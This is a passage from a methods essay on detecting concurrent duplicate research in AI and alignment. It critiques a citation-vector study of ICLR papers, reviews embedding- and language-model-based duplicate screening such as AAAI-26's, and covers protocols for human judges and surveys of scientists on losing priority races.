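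Huang looked for papers from the same year whose future vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, and then applied several filters.

| Stage | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Same year, similarity of 0.9 or more | 483,809 |
| No author in common | 482,850 |
| Three or more ICLR citations each | 334 |
| Both papers assigned to a topic | 162 |
| Both papers in the same topic | 4 |

The steep fall at the third row occurs because a paper with only one descendant has a future vector that is roughly that descendant's past vector. Two papers that share their only descendant therefore get nearly the same future vector. Huang's two most similar pairs, both with scores of 0.999, each consisted of papers on unrelated topics. One paired a method for representing networks with a paper on least-squares regression.

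For the later rows, a program had sorted the submissions into 113 topics by title and abstract, leaving 12,102 papers, about a third, without a topic. Only four of the 162 remaining pairs (2.5%) were on the same topic.

Huang then checked the pairs' citations separately. A pair passed if neither paper cited the other and their co-citation rate was at least 0.20. Of the 80 most similar pairs, 61 passed (76.25%), as did 115 of all 162 (71%) and 975 of the 483,809 pairs in the unfiltered pool (0.20%). Lowering the minimum co-citation rate to 0.10 raises the share of the top 80 that pass to 85%, and raising the minimum to 0.50 reduces that share to 46%. Within those 80, a higher similarity score did not predict a higher co-citation rate.

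Huang concludes that simultaneous discoveries appear to be about ten times rarer in AI than in physics, and offers three explanations. First, preprints spread ideas well before the ICLR deadline, so work that would have been parallel in a field that publishes in journals becomes one paper citing another. Second, nine years of ICLR cover three to five generations of topics, so a citation hierarchy has time to form around a simultaneous idea before both papers reach a conference. Third, papers often look alike because they target the same benchmark, which reflects a common predecessor rather than independent discovery.

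The argument about preprints is plausible, but it may better explain why duplicates are hard to see than why they are rare. If a team is already halfway through a project when a similar preprint appears, it will cite the preprint and finish its own paper, but the two projects are still concurrent duplicates. The argument about generations of topics is weaker, because the search only compares papers from the same year, and a long overall period gives those pairs no extra time. Benchmarks could explain why some apparent duplicates aren't independent, but not why so few candidates share a topic.

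### Testing the low count

The count may also be low because the search mostly failed to find duplicates. Huang lists the sizes of the ten largest topics, which range from 572 to 1,844 papers out of 24,011 with a topic. These sizes imply that two papers drawn at random from those 24,011 share a topic roughly 2 to 3% of the time, whatever the sizes of the other 103 topics. We would therefore expect three to five of 162 random pairs to be on the same topic, and Huang found four. The calculation is only approximate, because it ignores differences between years, and papers with several citations may be spread differently across topics. Still, a search that was picking up duplicates, or even closely related papers, should find many more same-topic pairs than random pairing would.

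The comparison with physics has a similar problem. Kim and colleagues found 18,417 candidates among some 644,000 papers. At the corresponding stage, Huang had 26 times as many candidates from a collection about one twenty-ninth the size. Simultaneous discoveries look far rarer in AI than in physics only after filters that Kim and colleagues did not apply to their count. They did not filter by topic, and their candidates included papers by the same authors. The two studies therefore have no common stage at which to compare rates.

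Huang's citation check is not enough to support the result. It measures whether later articles cite both papers in a pair, but the future vectors already come from the articles that cite each paper, so the check partly tests the method against its own input. The check is also easy to pass. If a paper has three, four or five citers, one later article that also cites the other paper is enough to reach the 0.20 threshold. Huang puts "precision" in quotation marks and notes that the result applies only to pairs with enough citations. Huang's 76.25% is not comparable with the 80% from Kim and colleagues, because Huang used an automatic rule and they examined their 80 cases by hand.

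Huang's requirement that neither paper cites the other is the most serious flaw for a study of duplication, because teams that discover they have done the same work often say so. In *Measuring disruption and Claude Scholar plugin* (2026), a newsletter post written as YY, Ahn explains that papers which make the same breakthrough cite each other, which is why the disruption index fails on them. Kim and colleagues identified their 34 independent cases by finding authors who acknowledged the other team. Huang's rule would exclude any pair whose acknowledgement was a citation, as well as the two Matryoshka projects, because the second team credited the first.

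Huang's figures suggest that the rule affects the most interesting pairs. In the whole pool, 562 of the 483,809 pairs (0.12%) include a direct citation. Among the 80 most similar pairs after filtering, seven do (almost 9%). Some of the seven may be follow-ups, and others may be concurrent projects whose authors acknowledged the overlap, but all seven count as failures under the rule. The rule does not explain the drop to four same-topic pairs, since Huang counted those before applying the check.

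The restriction to ICLR removes many more duplicates. If one team submits to ICLR and the other submits to ICML or posts on LessWrong, the pair never enters the search. If ICLR received a random third of the papers on some topic, only about a ninth of the duplicate pairs would have both papers in the collection. Within the collection, 62% of submissions have usable vectors, so if the gaps are also random, only about 38% of the remaining pairs can be compared. The requirement of three citations from other ICLR submissions reduces the number again, and citations from NeurIPS papers or laboratory websites do not count. The topic filter then dropped 172 of the 334 remaining pairs, possibly including duplicates, because the program had assigned no topic to at least one paper in each pair.

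The vectors are also unstable. When Huang retrained them with the same settings but generated the random walks in a different order, the new disruptiveness rankings were almost unrelated to the original ones (the correlations were slightly negative). With three different random starting points, the rankings agreed only moderately, with a correlation of about 0.55. Huang tested the rankings of individual papers, not the search for pairs, but the pairs come from the same vectors, so a second run might well produce a different list of candidates.

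That leaves the one same-topic pair among the top 80, which Huang calls the first simultaneous discovery that the procedure confirmed at ICLR. Both papers are from 2023, and their titles describe different problems. *Toward Learning Geometric Eigen-Lengths Crucial for Robotic Fitting Tasks* is about learning which measurements determine whether an object will fit somewhere. *A Massively Parallel Benchmark for Safe Dexterous Manipulation* offers a set of tests for robot hands that must handle objects safely. The approaches differ too, since the first paper proposes something for a system to learn and the second proposes a benchmark. A close reading might turn up a shared idea, but judging by their titles, they are related robotics papers rather than duplicates. If that is right, Huang's search confirmed no concurrent duplicates, and it provides almost no evidence of how common they are in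 machine learning.

For alignment research, it is better to keep pairs in which one paper cites the other and read the citing sentence. "We extend the method of A" indicates a follow-up. "Concurrently with our work, A proposed a similar method" is a claim that both projects were already under way, which an investigator can check with the timing test. A mention in a long list of related work doesn't show which case applies, so that pair needs the same further checks as two papers that never cite each other.

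## Finding duplicates through text comparison

Two teams with the same idea may never cite each other, and a forum post may cite almost nothing. Each document still has to describe its idea, so an investigator can compare the descriptions. Like bibliographic coupling, text comparison works as soon as a paper appears.

The simplest text comparison looks for shared wording. Kashnitsky, Kandala and colleagues (2021), in *How near-duplicate detection improves editors' and authors' publishing experience*, examined 4.6 million manuscripts submitted to more than 2,000 Elsevier journals between January 2018 and October 2020. They split the titles and abstracts into short runs of consecutive words and flagged two manuscripts as near-duplicates when the Jaccard overlap between their sets of runs exceeded 0.8. A quarter of the manuscripts had an earlier near-duplicate, usually because the authors were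 resubmitting a rejected paper, and 2.5% were under consideration at more than one journal at once.

As Kashnitsky and colleagues note, this technique cannot detect paraphrases. Independent teams write their own sentences, so it would miss nearly all concurrent duplicates. It is better suited to grouping versions of the same project.

### From a paper to a similarity score

A text embedding is also a list of numbers, usually several hundred, but a model computes it from a document's wording instead of its citations. Some widely used models for research papers were still trained to judge similarity using citations. *SPECTER* (Cohan, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) trained a language model on records of which papers cite which. *SciRepEval* (Singh, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2022) then introduced SPECTER2, trained on ten times as much data, from 23 fields.

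Training uses groups of three papers: a query paper $Q$, a paper $P^+$ that $Q$ cites, and a paper $P^-$ that it doesn't cite. If $d$ is the distance between two embeddings, training tries to reduce

$$L = \max\{\,d(Q,P^+) - d(Q,P^-) + 1,\; 0\,\}$$

Suppose the cited paper is at distance 3.0 from the query and the uncited one is at 3.4. The loss is 0.6, so training pulls the cited paper closer and pushes the uncited one away. The loss reaches zero once the uncited paper is at least one unit further from the query than the cited one. Singh and colleagues deliberately made some of the uncited papers difficult by choosing ones that the query doesn't cite but one of its references does.

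Ostendorff, Rethmeier and colleagues (2022), in *Neighborhood Contrastive Learning for Scientific Document Representations with Citation Embeddings*, argue that single citations are a noisy guide to similarity. Authors may cite out of politeness or policy, and very similar papers may not cite each other, as often happens with concurrent duplicates. Their model, SciNCL, first places every paper in a space based on the whole citation network. It is then trained to treat near neighbours in that space as similar and somewhat more distant papers as dissimilar, with a gap between the two groups. Two papers can therefore count as similar in training even if neither cites the other.

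Because both models learned from citations, a high text score and a high coupling score are not fully independent evidence. The models also read only the title and abstract, so they miss ideas that appear only in the body of a paper. Singh and colleagues warn that SPECTER2 may do worse without an abstract. Many forum posts have none, so an investigator can write a short abstract for each, in a consistent format, before computing scores.

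The usual score for a pair is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which can be misleading. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Ideation Space*, measured SPECTER2 similarities between short statements of research problems. Related pairs averaged 0.942, and pairs that should not match averaged 0.836. A similarity of 0.85 sounds high but is close to the average for mismatched pairs, so the investigator has to set the cut-off using pairs that people have already labelled.

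Rescaling the scores causes a further problem. OpenReview, a platform that many machine learning conferences use to handle submissions, combines SPECTER2 and SciNCL. For each model it computes a raw score for every pair in a batch, rescales those scores to between 0 and 1, and then averages the two models' results. The common way to rescale a score $s$ is

$$s' = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

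where $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in the batch. Suppose a pair has a raw score of 0.94. In a batch whose scores run from 0.70 to 0.96, it becomes $0.24/0.26 \approx 0.92$. In a batch that also contains an exact copy, so that the top score is 1.00, it becomes $0.24/0.30 = 0.80$. A cut-off of 0.9 would keep the pair in one batch and drop it in the other, although neither paper has changed.

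The organisers of AAAI-26, a large conference on artificial intelligence, met this problem when they compared their submissions with those of other venues. In *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions*, Wagstaff, Biswas and colleagues (2026) report that, among pairs with a shared author, 30% of AAAI-NeurIPS pairs scored at least 0.9, against 7% of AAAI-ICLR pairs. Each venue had its own scale, so these figures do not show that overlap with NeurIPS was four times as common. They recommend switching off the rescaling or using cosine similarity.

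OpenReview's guide, *How to Compute Affinity Scores Manually*, describes a tool for finding duplicate submissions within a conference. By default, it keeps each paper's five best matches and then the top 1% of scores. This cut returns pairs even if the conference has no duplicates, so the length of the list doesn't show how common they are. The tool also has a setting that keeps only pairs with a shared author, which must be off when searching for concurrent duplicates.

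### The AAAI-26 screening

The AAAI-26 organisers wanted to catch dual submissions, in which authors send the same or a very similar paper to more than one venue at the same time, or send several versions to one conference. After removing invalid submissions, they had 22,423 manuscripts under review. The screening had three steps:

1. OpenReview staff scored the similarity of titles and abstracts for every pair. They kept each manuscript's 400 best matches and, from those, the pairs with at least one author in common.
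2. The organisers had GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, compare the anonymised full texts and rate the overlap from 0 to 5 with a short explanation. For most other venues, they did this only for pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9. Within AAAI-26, they did it for all pairs with a shared author.
3. Three people read pairs that GPT-5 had rated 5 and, as time permitted, some it had rated 4. The organisers rejected a submission if all three agreed that it broke the rules.

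NeurIPS staff first compared titles and abstracts by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, and found 47 exact duplicates and nine highly similar pairs. Embeddings found cases that this simpler method had missed, and reading the full texts of the 100 pairs with the highest embedding scores led to nine more rejections. NeurIPS rejected 141 manuscripts in total, including exact copies that needed no full-text review.

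For comparison, the organisers also had GPT-5 read the 18,250 pairs from AAAI-26 with the highest similarity scores among those with no author in common. These pairs are the relevant ones for concurrent duplication.

| Pairs within AAAI-26 | Compared by GPT-5 | Rated 0–3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one shared author | 16,770 | 16,472 | 257 | 41 |
| No shared author | 18,250 | 18,209 | 37 | 4 |

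The 41 pairs without a shared author that GPT-5 rated 4 or 5 make up about 0.2% of those it read. This share doesn't measure independent duplication, because GPT-5 was prompted to judge whether the papers were "malicious attempts by the authors to thwart dual submission policies" or some other way of gaming the system. A rating of 4 meant extensive overlap with strong signs of a coordinated effort, and a 5 meant clear plagiarism. Two teams that independently had the same idea would show neither coordination nor plagiarism, so GPT-5 could have rated their papers 2 or 3, which would put them among the other 18,209 pairs.

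The 41 flagged pairs may also contain few independent duplicates, or none. The organisers reviewed three of the four pairs rated 5 and rejected all three. The rejections suggest copying, or one group submitting under different names, rather than two teams having the same idea. The figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on independent duplication at AAAI-26. It also covers all AI research, not just alignment.

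In one kind of dual submission that the organisers describe, two papers test slightly different solutions to the same problem on the same data, and the later paper doesn't mention the earlier one. A reader comparing only the texts could not tell this from concurrent duplication by two independent projects, and would need to check author lists, dates and the researchers' own accounts.

Title-and-abstract similarity was also only a moderate guide to overlap in the full texts. For pairs with a shared author, Spearman's rank correlation between the similarity score and GPT-5's rating was 0.494, where 1 means the two orderings are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated. Every pair was already among some manuscript's 400 best matches, and correlations usually shrink when the range is that narrow. But an investigator deciding which of the top pairs to read faces the same narrow range.

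GPT-5's ratings also changed between runs. The organisers ran the comparison 16 times on each of 37 pairs above the similarity cut-off. Most pairs kept the same rating, while some moved between neighbouring values. Replacing the numbers with letters made little difference over eight further runs. For the real screening, the organisers then used one run per pair, so a pair on the border between 3 and 4 could get either rating by chance.

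Wagstaff and colleagues suspect that recall was low, because human reviewers rejected some very similar pairs that GPT-5 had rated only 2. Precision was higher. Among the pairs that GPT-5 rated 5 and people then reviewed, 39 of the 49 from comparisons with other venues led to a rejection, as did 12 of the 21 pairs of AAAI-26 papers with a shared author. Both measures concern rule-breaking, so they don't show how well GPT-5 would recognise an honest duplicate.

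The account also gives the number of possible pairs as 502 million, which counts every pair twice. The number of distinct pairs is $22{,}423 \times 22{,}422 / 2$, or about 251 million, so a rate calculated from the larger figure would be half its true size. The figure of 9 million pairs left after the 400-match limit also includes some double counting, because two manuscripts that appear in each other's lists count twice.

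GPT-5 also read only a small share of the similar pairs without a common author. Wagstaff and colleagues report that 4.6% of the 9 million retained pairs scored about 0.917 or higher. That is roughly 410,000 entries, or at least 200,000 distinct pairs, and very few of them can have had a common author. GPT-5 read 18,250 pairs, at most about a tenth of them. Similarity scores predict full-text overlap only moderately well, so many real duplicates could be among the unread pairs.

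An alignment study could reuse most of this procedure, but it would drop pairs with shared authors instead of keeping them, ask the language model about the papers' content rather than the authors' motives, and run each comparison several times. It should also have people read some of the pairs that score below the cut-off.

### Comparing problem, method and finding

A single similarity score for two abstracts combines several kinds of similarity. Two papers on steering chatbots towards politeness may score highly because they share a subject, even if one adds a vector to the activations and the other edits the model's weights. An alternative is to split each paper into its problem, method and findings, and compare each part separately.

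| Problem | Method | Findings | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Agree | Concurrent duplicate, if authors and dates fit |
| Same | Same | Conflict | Concurrent duplicate with conflicting results |
| Same | Different | Either | Competing approaches |
| Different | Same | Either | One technique with two uses |

A single similarity score can easily miss the duplicates in the second row, because two abstracts that report opposite results have less in common. These may be the most valuable duplicates to find, since they show that at least one result needs another look.

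Liu and colleagues built a system of this kind from 259,340 AI preprints. They selected pairs in which one paper cites the other and the two also share at least ten references or at least ten later citing papers. A language model decided whether the problem, the method or the findings connected each pair. They then trained three versions of SPECTER2, one for each part. The similarity between papers A and B on part $k$ is

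$$\text{sim}_k(A,B) = \cos\big(E_k(A),\,E_k(B)\big)$$

where $E_k$ is the version trained for that part. This training separated related from unrelated pairs far more clearly than the original model did. For problem statements, the averages became 0.792 and 0.058, compared with 0.942 and 0.836 before.

The gain in search was smaller. For 500 submissions to ICLR 2025, Liu and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to pick out the relevant earlier work from the reference lists and reviews. The first 30 results from the three-part system contained 32.9% of that work, against 28.2% for SPECTER2 and 27.6% for BM25, a standard keyword search. With 90 results, the three-part system found 48.3%. Duplicates should be easier to find than relevant earlier work, which is a broader category, but these figures still suggest that reading only the top few matches is risky.

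Differences in vocabulary caused one failure. A research proposal applied "probabilistic opinion pooling" to question answering. This is an established statistical technique, usually called "linear opinion pooling", but the system did not match the two names. It gave the proposal a novelty score of 9.79 on a ten-point scale, while human experts gave it 5.67. Independent teams often choose different names for the same thing. The two Matryoshka teams happened to use the same name, but if one had written about "nested dictionaries", a text search might have ranked the pair much lower. An investigator can reduce this risk by rewriting each method in plain terms, without the authors' labels, before comparing.

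### Which novelty scores to trust

Researchers have also built scores for a paper's novelty compared with earlier work. A good novelty score should fall when somebody has already published the same idea, so tests of these scores also show which methods can detect a duplicate. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) tested ten systems on 100 papers from each of ten topics in AI. It added copies, paraphrases or individual claims from each paper to the earlier literature and checked whether the paper's novelty score fell. A score that moved at random would pass about half the time. The table gives pass rates for five of the systems.

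| System | Exact copy | Paraphrase | A quarter of the claims, spread over other papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest paper's embedding | 100% | 99% | 66% |
| Density of nearby embeddings | 99% | 97% | 53% |
| NovaScore, which checks claims one by one with a language model | 73% | 49% | 43% |
| AI Scientist judge, a language model with literature search (three topics only) | 70% | 73% | 50% |
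| RAG-Novelty, a language model's rating from 1 to 10 | 28% | 26% | 24% |

Embeddings recognised copies and paraphrases almost perfectly and were cheap to run, but they did much worse when only part of a paper was shared. RAG-Novelty's score often did not fall even when the earlier papers included an exact copy, and in most of these failures it did not change at all. OpenNovelty, a tenth system that writes its assessment in prose and cites evidence, did better in a smaller test on 100 papers. It identified every exact copy and at least 96% of the paraphrases, with no false alarms on 99 unaltered cases. It also caught 76 to 78% of the cases where the claims were spread over other papers.

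Liu and Zhai also ran a more realistic test, using 197 cases from ICLR reviews in which a reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming a specific earlier work. Adding the named work to the comparison collection lowered the nearest-distance score in only 25% of cases, because the score changes only if that work becomes the closest match. The named work was typically the eighth closest. OpenReview's default of five matches per paper would probably have missed more than half of these cases, while a list of 20 might have caught most. The test used collections of one to two thousand papers, and the named work would probably rank lower in a larger collection.

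Reviewers' novelty ratings, which ICLR collected in 2022 and 2023, are an unreliable test of a duplicate detector. Liu and Zhai found that RAG-Novelty's scores correlated strongly with the ratings of technical novelty ($\rho = 0.69$), even though the system had failed to detect exact copies. The correlation disappeared among accepted papers, and it barely changed when Liu and Zhai gave the system the search results for a different, randomly chosen paper. The scores apparently reflected the general quality of the title and abstract. A set of confirmed duplicates and confirmed near misses is a better test.

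### Are papers becoming more alike?

Text comparison can also suggest that duplication is rising when something else is changing. In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) measured whether papers increasingly resemble earlier work. They took 300 papers a year from 2015 to 2025 in each of eight fields, including machine learning, medicine and chemistry, and compared each of the 26,400 papers with 3,000 from the preceding five years. They kept that number fixed because the literature is growing, and a larger comparison set would give later papers more chances of a match.

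Doron-Arad and Mossel split the papers into overlapping passages of 160 words and computed an embedding for each. Two passages matched if their cosine similarity was at least 0.84 and they shared at least six distinctive terms but no run of five identical words. They excluded pairs of papers with a shared author. On average, matching passages covered 0.432% of a paper's text in 2015 to 2020 and 1.343% in 2025, 3.11 times as much (95% interval 2.73 to 3.52). The increase came from a rise in the share of papers with at least one match, which reached 25.2% in 2025. In a second database, Europe PMC, coverage rose from 1.556% to 2.972%.

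The result held up in several checks. Papers on bioinformatics had almost no matches with papers on climate change, so the method wasn't just matching general scientific prose. The trend also persisted across different cut-offs and after adjustments for paper length and journal. Doron-Arad and Mossel think language models that help with writing are a plausible cause, but they do not claim to have shown it. The rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so language models are unlikely to explain all of it.

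This is evidence that writing has become more similar, but it doesn't show that concurrent duplicates have become more common. In 2025, papers with at least one match had on average about 5% of their text matched, which could be a few passages of background or standard methods. The comparison also matched each paper only against papers from earlier calendar years, so it would have missed a pair of duplicates published in May and June of the same year.

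Doron-Arad and Mossel also looked for shared ideas. They had one language model summarise each passage in at most 20 words, without access to the passage it had matched. A second model, given only the two summaries, judged whether they stated the same idea. It found 614 such pairs among 9,943 matches, or 6.2%. The annual number was 3.55 times as high in 2021 to 2025 as in the six years before. The model compared single scientific statements, not the papers' main contributions, so a shared idea could be a minor point in both papers. The low share shows that close wording rarely meant the same idea, although the judging was deliberately strict.

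Because of this trend, a fixed similarity cut-off may flag more pairs in 2025 than in 2018 even if real duplication has not changed. The investigator should label a sample of pairs from each year and check the cut-off's precision year by year.

### A protocol for human judges

People have to make the final decision on each candidate, and their answers depend on what they are asked. Novelty in general is a poor question. Liu and colleagues analysed expert ratings of 98 research ideas on a ten-point novelty scale and found that two experts gave the same score only 19.6% of the time, with an average difference of 1.8 points. A duplication study can ask narrower questions with fewer possible answers:

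1. Do the two papers address the same problem? (Yes, partly or no.)
2. Do they use the same central mechanism, ignoring differences in settings, models and datasets? (Yes, partly or no.)
3. Do their main findings agree, conflict or concern different things?
4. Which sentence in each paper best supports the answers to questions 1 and 2?

A pair counts as the same work if the answers to questions 1 and 2 are both yes. Question 3 doesn't affect that decision, but the investigator will use it to judge whether the second paper was useful as a replication. The quoted sentences let somebody else check a disputed decision.

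Judges should not see author names, affiliations, dates, acknowledgements or similarity scores. The investigator should also remove sentences in which one team acknowledges the other's work, because these would give judges the answer. Someone else can then use the dates and citing sentences to apply the timing test and check that the teams were separate. In a small field, judges will still recognise some papers. They should report this so that another judge can take the pair where possible.

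Judges who know that a program flagged every pair will expect duplicates, so the set they see should include other pairs too. The investigator can add pairs from just below the search's cut-off, random pairs on the same topic and some known duplicates, then shuffle the full set. The known duplicates also show whether judges recognise a real case.

Three independent judges per pair is reasonable. The AAAI-26 organisers rejected a non-identical submission only when all three reviewers agreed, which makes sense when a mistake punishes an innocent author. For counting, a majority is usually better. If there are 20 real duplicates and 1,000 other pairs, and each judge independently recognises 80% of the real duplicates and wrongly accepts 5% of the other pairs, a majority rule would count about 25 duplicates, 18 of them real, while a unanimous rule would count only about 10.

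| Rule | Real duplicates accepted | Other pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 16 | 50 |
| Two of three | 18 | 7 |
| All three | 10 | 0 |

In practice, judges make some of the same mistakes, so the gain from adding more of them is smaller than this.

The investigator also has to report how far the judges agreed. The raw percentage is misleading because most pairs are obviously not duplicates. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two judges:

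$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs on which the two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each accepts a pair. Suppose that, out of 200 pairs, both judges accept 12, both reject 176, and each accepts six that the other rejects. They agree on 94% of pairs, but each accepts only 9%, so they would agree on about 84% by chance. Kappa is then about 0.63.

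Krippendorff's alpha is more suitable when there are three judges, missing answers or ordered options such as "yes, partly, no". It is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Liu and colleagues calculated an alpha of 0.236 for the expert novelty ratings. Two annotators who rated the relevance of search results on a three-point scale had a kappa of 0.64. The tasks and statistics differ, but the gap suggests that people agree more easily on a concrete question with few possible answers.

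A language model can do some of the rating by answering the same questions on the same blinded texts. Wagstaff and colleagues say that nobody has yet validated their GPT-5 tool against human judgements, so a duplication study should have people and the model rate a shared sample before relying on the model for the rest.

Before the main round, judges should practise on about 20 pairs that will not count towards the results, and the investigator should rewrite any question that they interpret differently. In the main round, the investigator calculates alpha for each question from the judges' independent answers, before they discuss disagreements. If alpha is low for question 2, it will usually be because judges describe the mechanism at different levels of detail. The investigator should then add worked examples of what counts as the same mechanism to the instructions and give the judges a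 new set of pairs.

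## Asking researchers and reading project records

Citation and text searches miss repeated failures and projects that teams dropped after seeing the same result in print. Suppose four groups in turn spend two months each trying the same change to SAE training, find that it doesn't help, and don't write it up. The last three groups have spent a combined six months on a question that the first had already answered, but there are no papers to compare.

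Project records can reveal some of this hidden work. Scientific American reports that a Stanford University team led by the political scientist Neil Malhotra traced 221 sociological studies from 2002 to 2012. A US project that helps social scientists carry out studies had recorded them all, so the team could count those that were never published. These included most of the studies with null results, which other researchers may therefore have repeated without knowing it.

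Alignment research has no such register covering the whole field, so the investigator has to ask the people who did the projects.

### Surveys on losing the race to publish

The classic survey, Warren Hagstrom's *Competition in Science* (1974), used probability samples of US scientists in the formal, physical and biological sciences. More than 60% had lost priority at least once because another scientist published the discovery first. About a third were concerned that this would happen to their current work.

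In 1966 Hagstrom posted questionnaires to mathematicians, statisticians, physicists, chemists and biologists at universities with graduate programmes, and telephoned people who didn't reply (Hong and Walsh, 2008, *For Money or Glory?*). He received 1,947 replies, a response rate of 89%. He asked, "How concerned are you that you might be anticipated in your current research?" The answers ranged from "not at all concerned" to "I have already been anticipated".

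The 60% figure covers whole careers, so it is not a duplication rate. If each project has the same independent chance $r$ of losing out, the chance that it happens at least once in $N$ projects is

$$1-(1-r)^N$$

A result of 60% implies that $r$ is about 9% for scientists who have done 10 projects, 4.5% for those who have done 20, and 2% for those who have done 50. Hagstrom also found that scientists who published a lot and were cited often were more likely to have lost priority, perhaps partly because they had done more projects in which they could lose it.

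Hong and Walsh compared Hagstrom's data with a 1998 survey that included the same question about concern. In total, 399 scientists responded to the later survey, 51% of those eligible, and the comparison used 202 of them.

| At least slightly concerned about losing priority | 1966 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental biology | 63% | 81% |
| Mathematics | 60% | 68% |
| Physics | 68% | 67% |
| All three fields | 64% | 74% |

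Nearly all the growth was in biology, and biologists also made up a larger share of the 1998 sample. With the 1966 mix of fields, the 1998 total would be about 72%. These answers measure worry, which can grow even if the number of lost races doesn't.

The share of scientists who did not feel safe discussing their current research with everyone doing similar work rose from 49% to 72%. In the 1998 data, concern about losing priority was the strongest predictor of this secrecy. Researchers who face the most competition may therefore be the least willing to describe a current project to a stranger, so a survey on duplication should ask about projects that have ended.

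### Races in structural biology

The best measurements come from a field whose records show projects before publication. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied structural biology, which works out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require authors to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public database. The database keeps a deposit secret until its release, usually two to six months later and around the time the paper comes out. If no paper appears, the database releases the structure after a year anyway, so it also includes projects that produced a structure but were never published in a journal.

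The field also makes duplicates easy to recognise. Scientists usually want the structure of a known protein, and they solve 91% of proteins with the same technique, X-ray crystallography. The database itself measures how closely the amino acid sequences of two proteins match. Hill and Stein's *Online Appendix* (2024) gives the steps they used to find races:

1. They grouped structures whose sequences were at least 50% similar, and took the first one released in each group as the winner.
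2. They removed later deposits that had an author in common with the winner.
3. They kept a later deposit only if it had entered the database before the winner's release.

The last step is a strict form of the timing test, because a team that deposited its structure before a rival's was released could not have started from the rival's. Hill and Stein also excluded very large proteins, papers linked to 15 or more structures, and pairs released less than two weeks apart.

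They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 projects, or about 5% of the 67,297 in the period. In one race, a team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited the structure of a protein complex on 27 March 2013, and a team at Leiden University deposited a structure of the same complex a week later. The Irvine structure came out in June and the Leiden one in August. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations over five years. The Leiden paper appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

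The 5% figure covers only races in which both teams had essentially finished. Many depositors also report when they collected their experimental data, which reveals teams that lost partway through. Among the losing projects with usable data, 979 had already deposited a structure when the winning one became public, and another 1,778 had collected data but not yet deposited. Both groups count as concurrent duplication because their work was under way before the winner became public, so the true rate in structural biology is probably well above 5%. These counts also leave out teams that gave up before depositing anything.

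Teams that lost partway through often changed their projects. On average, they took 1.4 years longer to get from data collection to release than teams that had already deposited. They were more likely to include several proteins in one paper, and their titles used "structure" less often and words such as "function" and "mechanism" more often. Comparing only the finished papers could miss these duplicates, because the losing teams had deliberately made their papers different.

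### The penalty for finishing second

To estimate the effect of losing, Hill and Stein compared the winner and loser of each late-stage race, adjusting for the teams' experience, location and past output. Losing projects were 2.6 percentage points less likely to be published than winning projects, which had a publication rate of 88%. They were also about 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals and received 21% fewer citations over five years. The loser thus received about 44% of the pair's citations, whereas in winner-take-all models it receives none.

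Most of the citation penalty came from where the papers appeared. When both papers were in ranked journals, the gap was 16%, and comparing papers within the same journal reduced it to 4%. Losing papers published within a month of the winner had no citation penalty, but those about eight months behind had a penalty of roughly 50%. Some of that difference may come from differences between the teams that take longer and those that don't, since a losing team can choose to delay and revise.

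Reputation could outweigh priority. A well-known laboratory that beat a less-known one received 65% of the pair's citations, while a less-known laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%. Over the next five years, scientists on losing teams also received 20% fewer citations to their other work, and the gap was 34% for those early in their careers.

Teams from highly ranked universities won slightly more often, so winning was not completely random. Based on their records before the race, winners could expect about 6% more citations than losers, which is too small a difference to explain the penalty. Hill and Stein also ranked the teams by order of database release, which matched the order of publication in only 83% of the 99 races with known publication dates. Mislabelling some winners as losers would make the estimated penalty too small.

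In September 2019, Hill and Stein also emailed 8,984 structural biologists, of whom 822 replied. They asked each to imagine having just completed a very promising project and to estimate the chance that another team would publish it first. They then asked what would happen if a rival's paper appeared in *Science*. The middle column below covers only the races most like this scenario, in which the loser learned of the rival early and at least one team published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*.

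| | All projects or races | Races most like the scenario | Scientists' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing the race before publication | 3% | 8% | 27% |
| Losing paper gets published | 85% | 98% | 67% |
| Citation penalty for the loser | 21% | 14% | 59% |

The scientists were too pessimistic on every measure, even in the closest comparison. The low response rate may exaggerate the gap, since only 9.1% of those contacted replied and people who worry about losing races may have been more willing to answer. Respondents may also have been thinking of looser kinds of overlap than a matching protein, as Hill and Stein acknowledge. Still, general impressions of how often duplication happens are a poor substitute for accounts of specific projects.

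None of these figures applies directly to alignment research. A protein has one correct structure, whereas two teams that improve SAEs can reach different designs. Structural biologists are also unusually secretive, and 80% of the respondents rarely or never circulate findings as preprints. Alignment researchers often post early, which should shorten the time a second team can work without knowing about the first.

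Alignment has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank, but a funder or mentoring programme that keeps dated project proposals could provide a partial one. It could compare the proposals confidentially and see which ones never led to a public result. The ICLR data that Huang used include rejected submissions, so they cover some finished work that might not appear elsewhere.

### The missing question in alignment surveys

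No published survey of alignment researchers appears to have measured how often another team carried out the same project. In 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions about the likelihood of an existential catastrophe to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. AE Studio's 2024 survey of alignment researchers covered timelines, the promise of different research approaches, and the researchers' own personalities and moral views. Neither survey included what became of the respondents' projects.

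Machine learning seems to have the same gap. *Everyone Else Does It* (2025), a study of preprints in computing, calls it a "common myth" that sharing findings as a preprint lets others publish them first, and says that researchers' perceptions of the risk may not match reality. But concurrent duplication starts before either team can read the other's work, so it could be a real risk even if the risk of rivals exploiting a preprint is a myth.

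### Acknowledgements as free evidence

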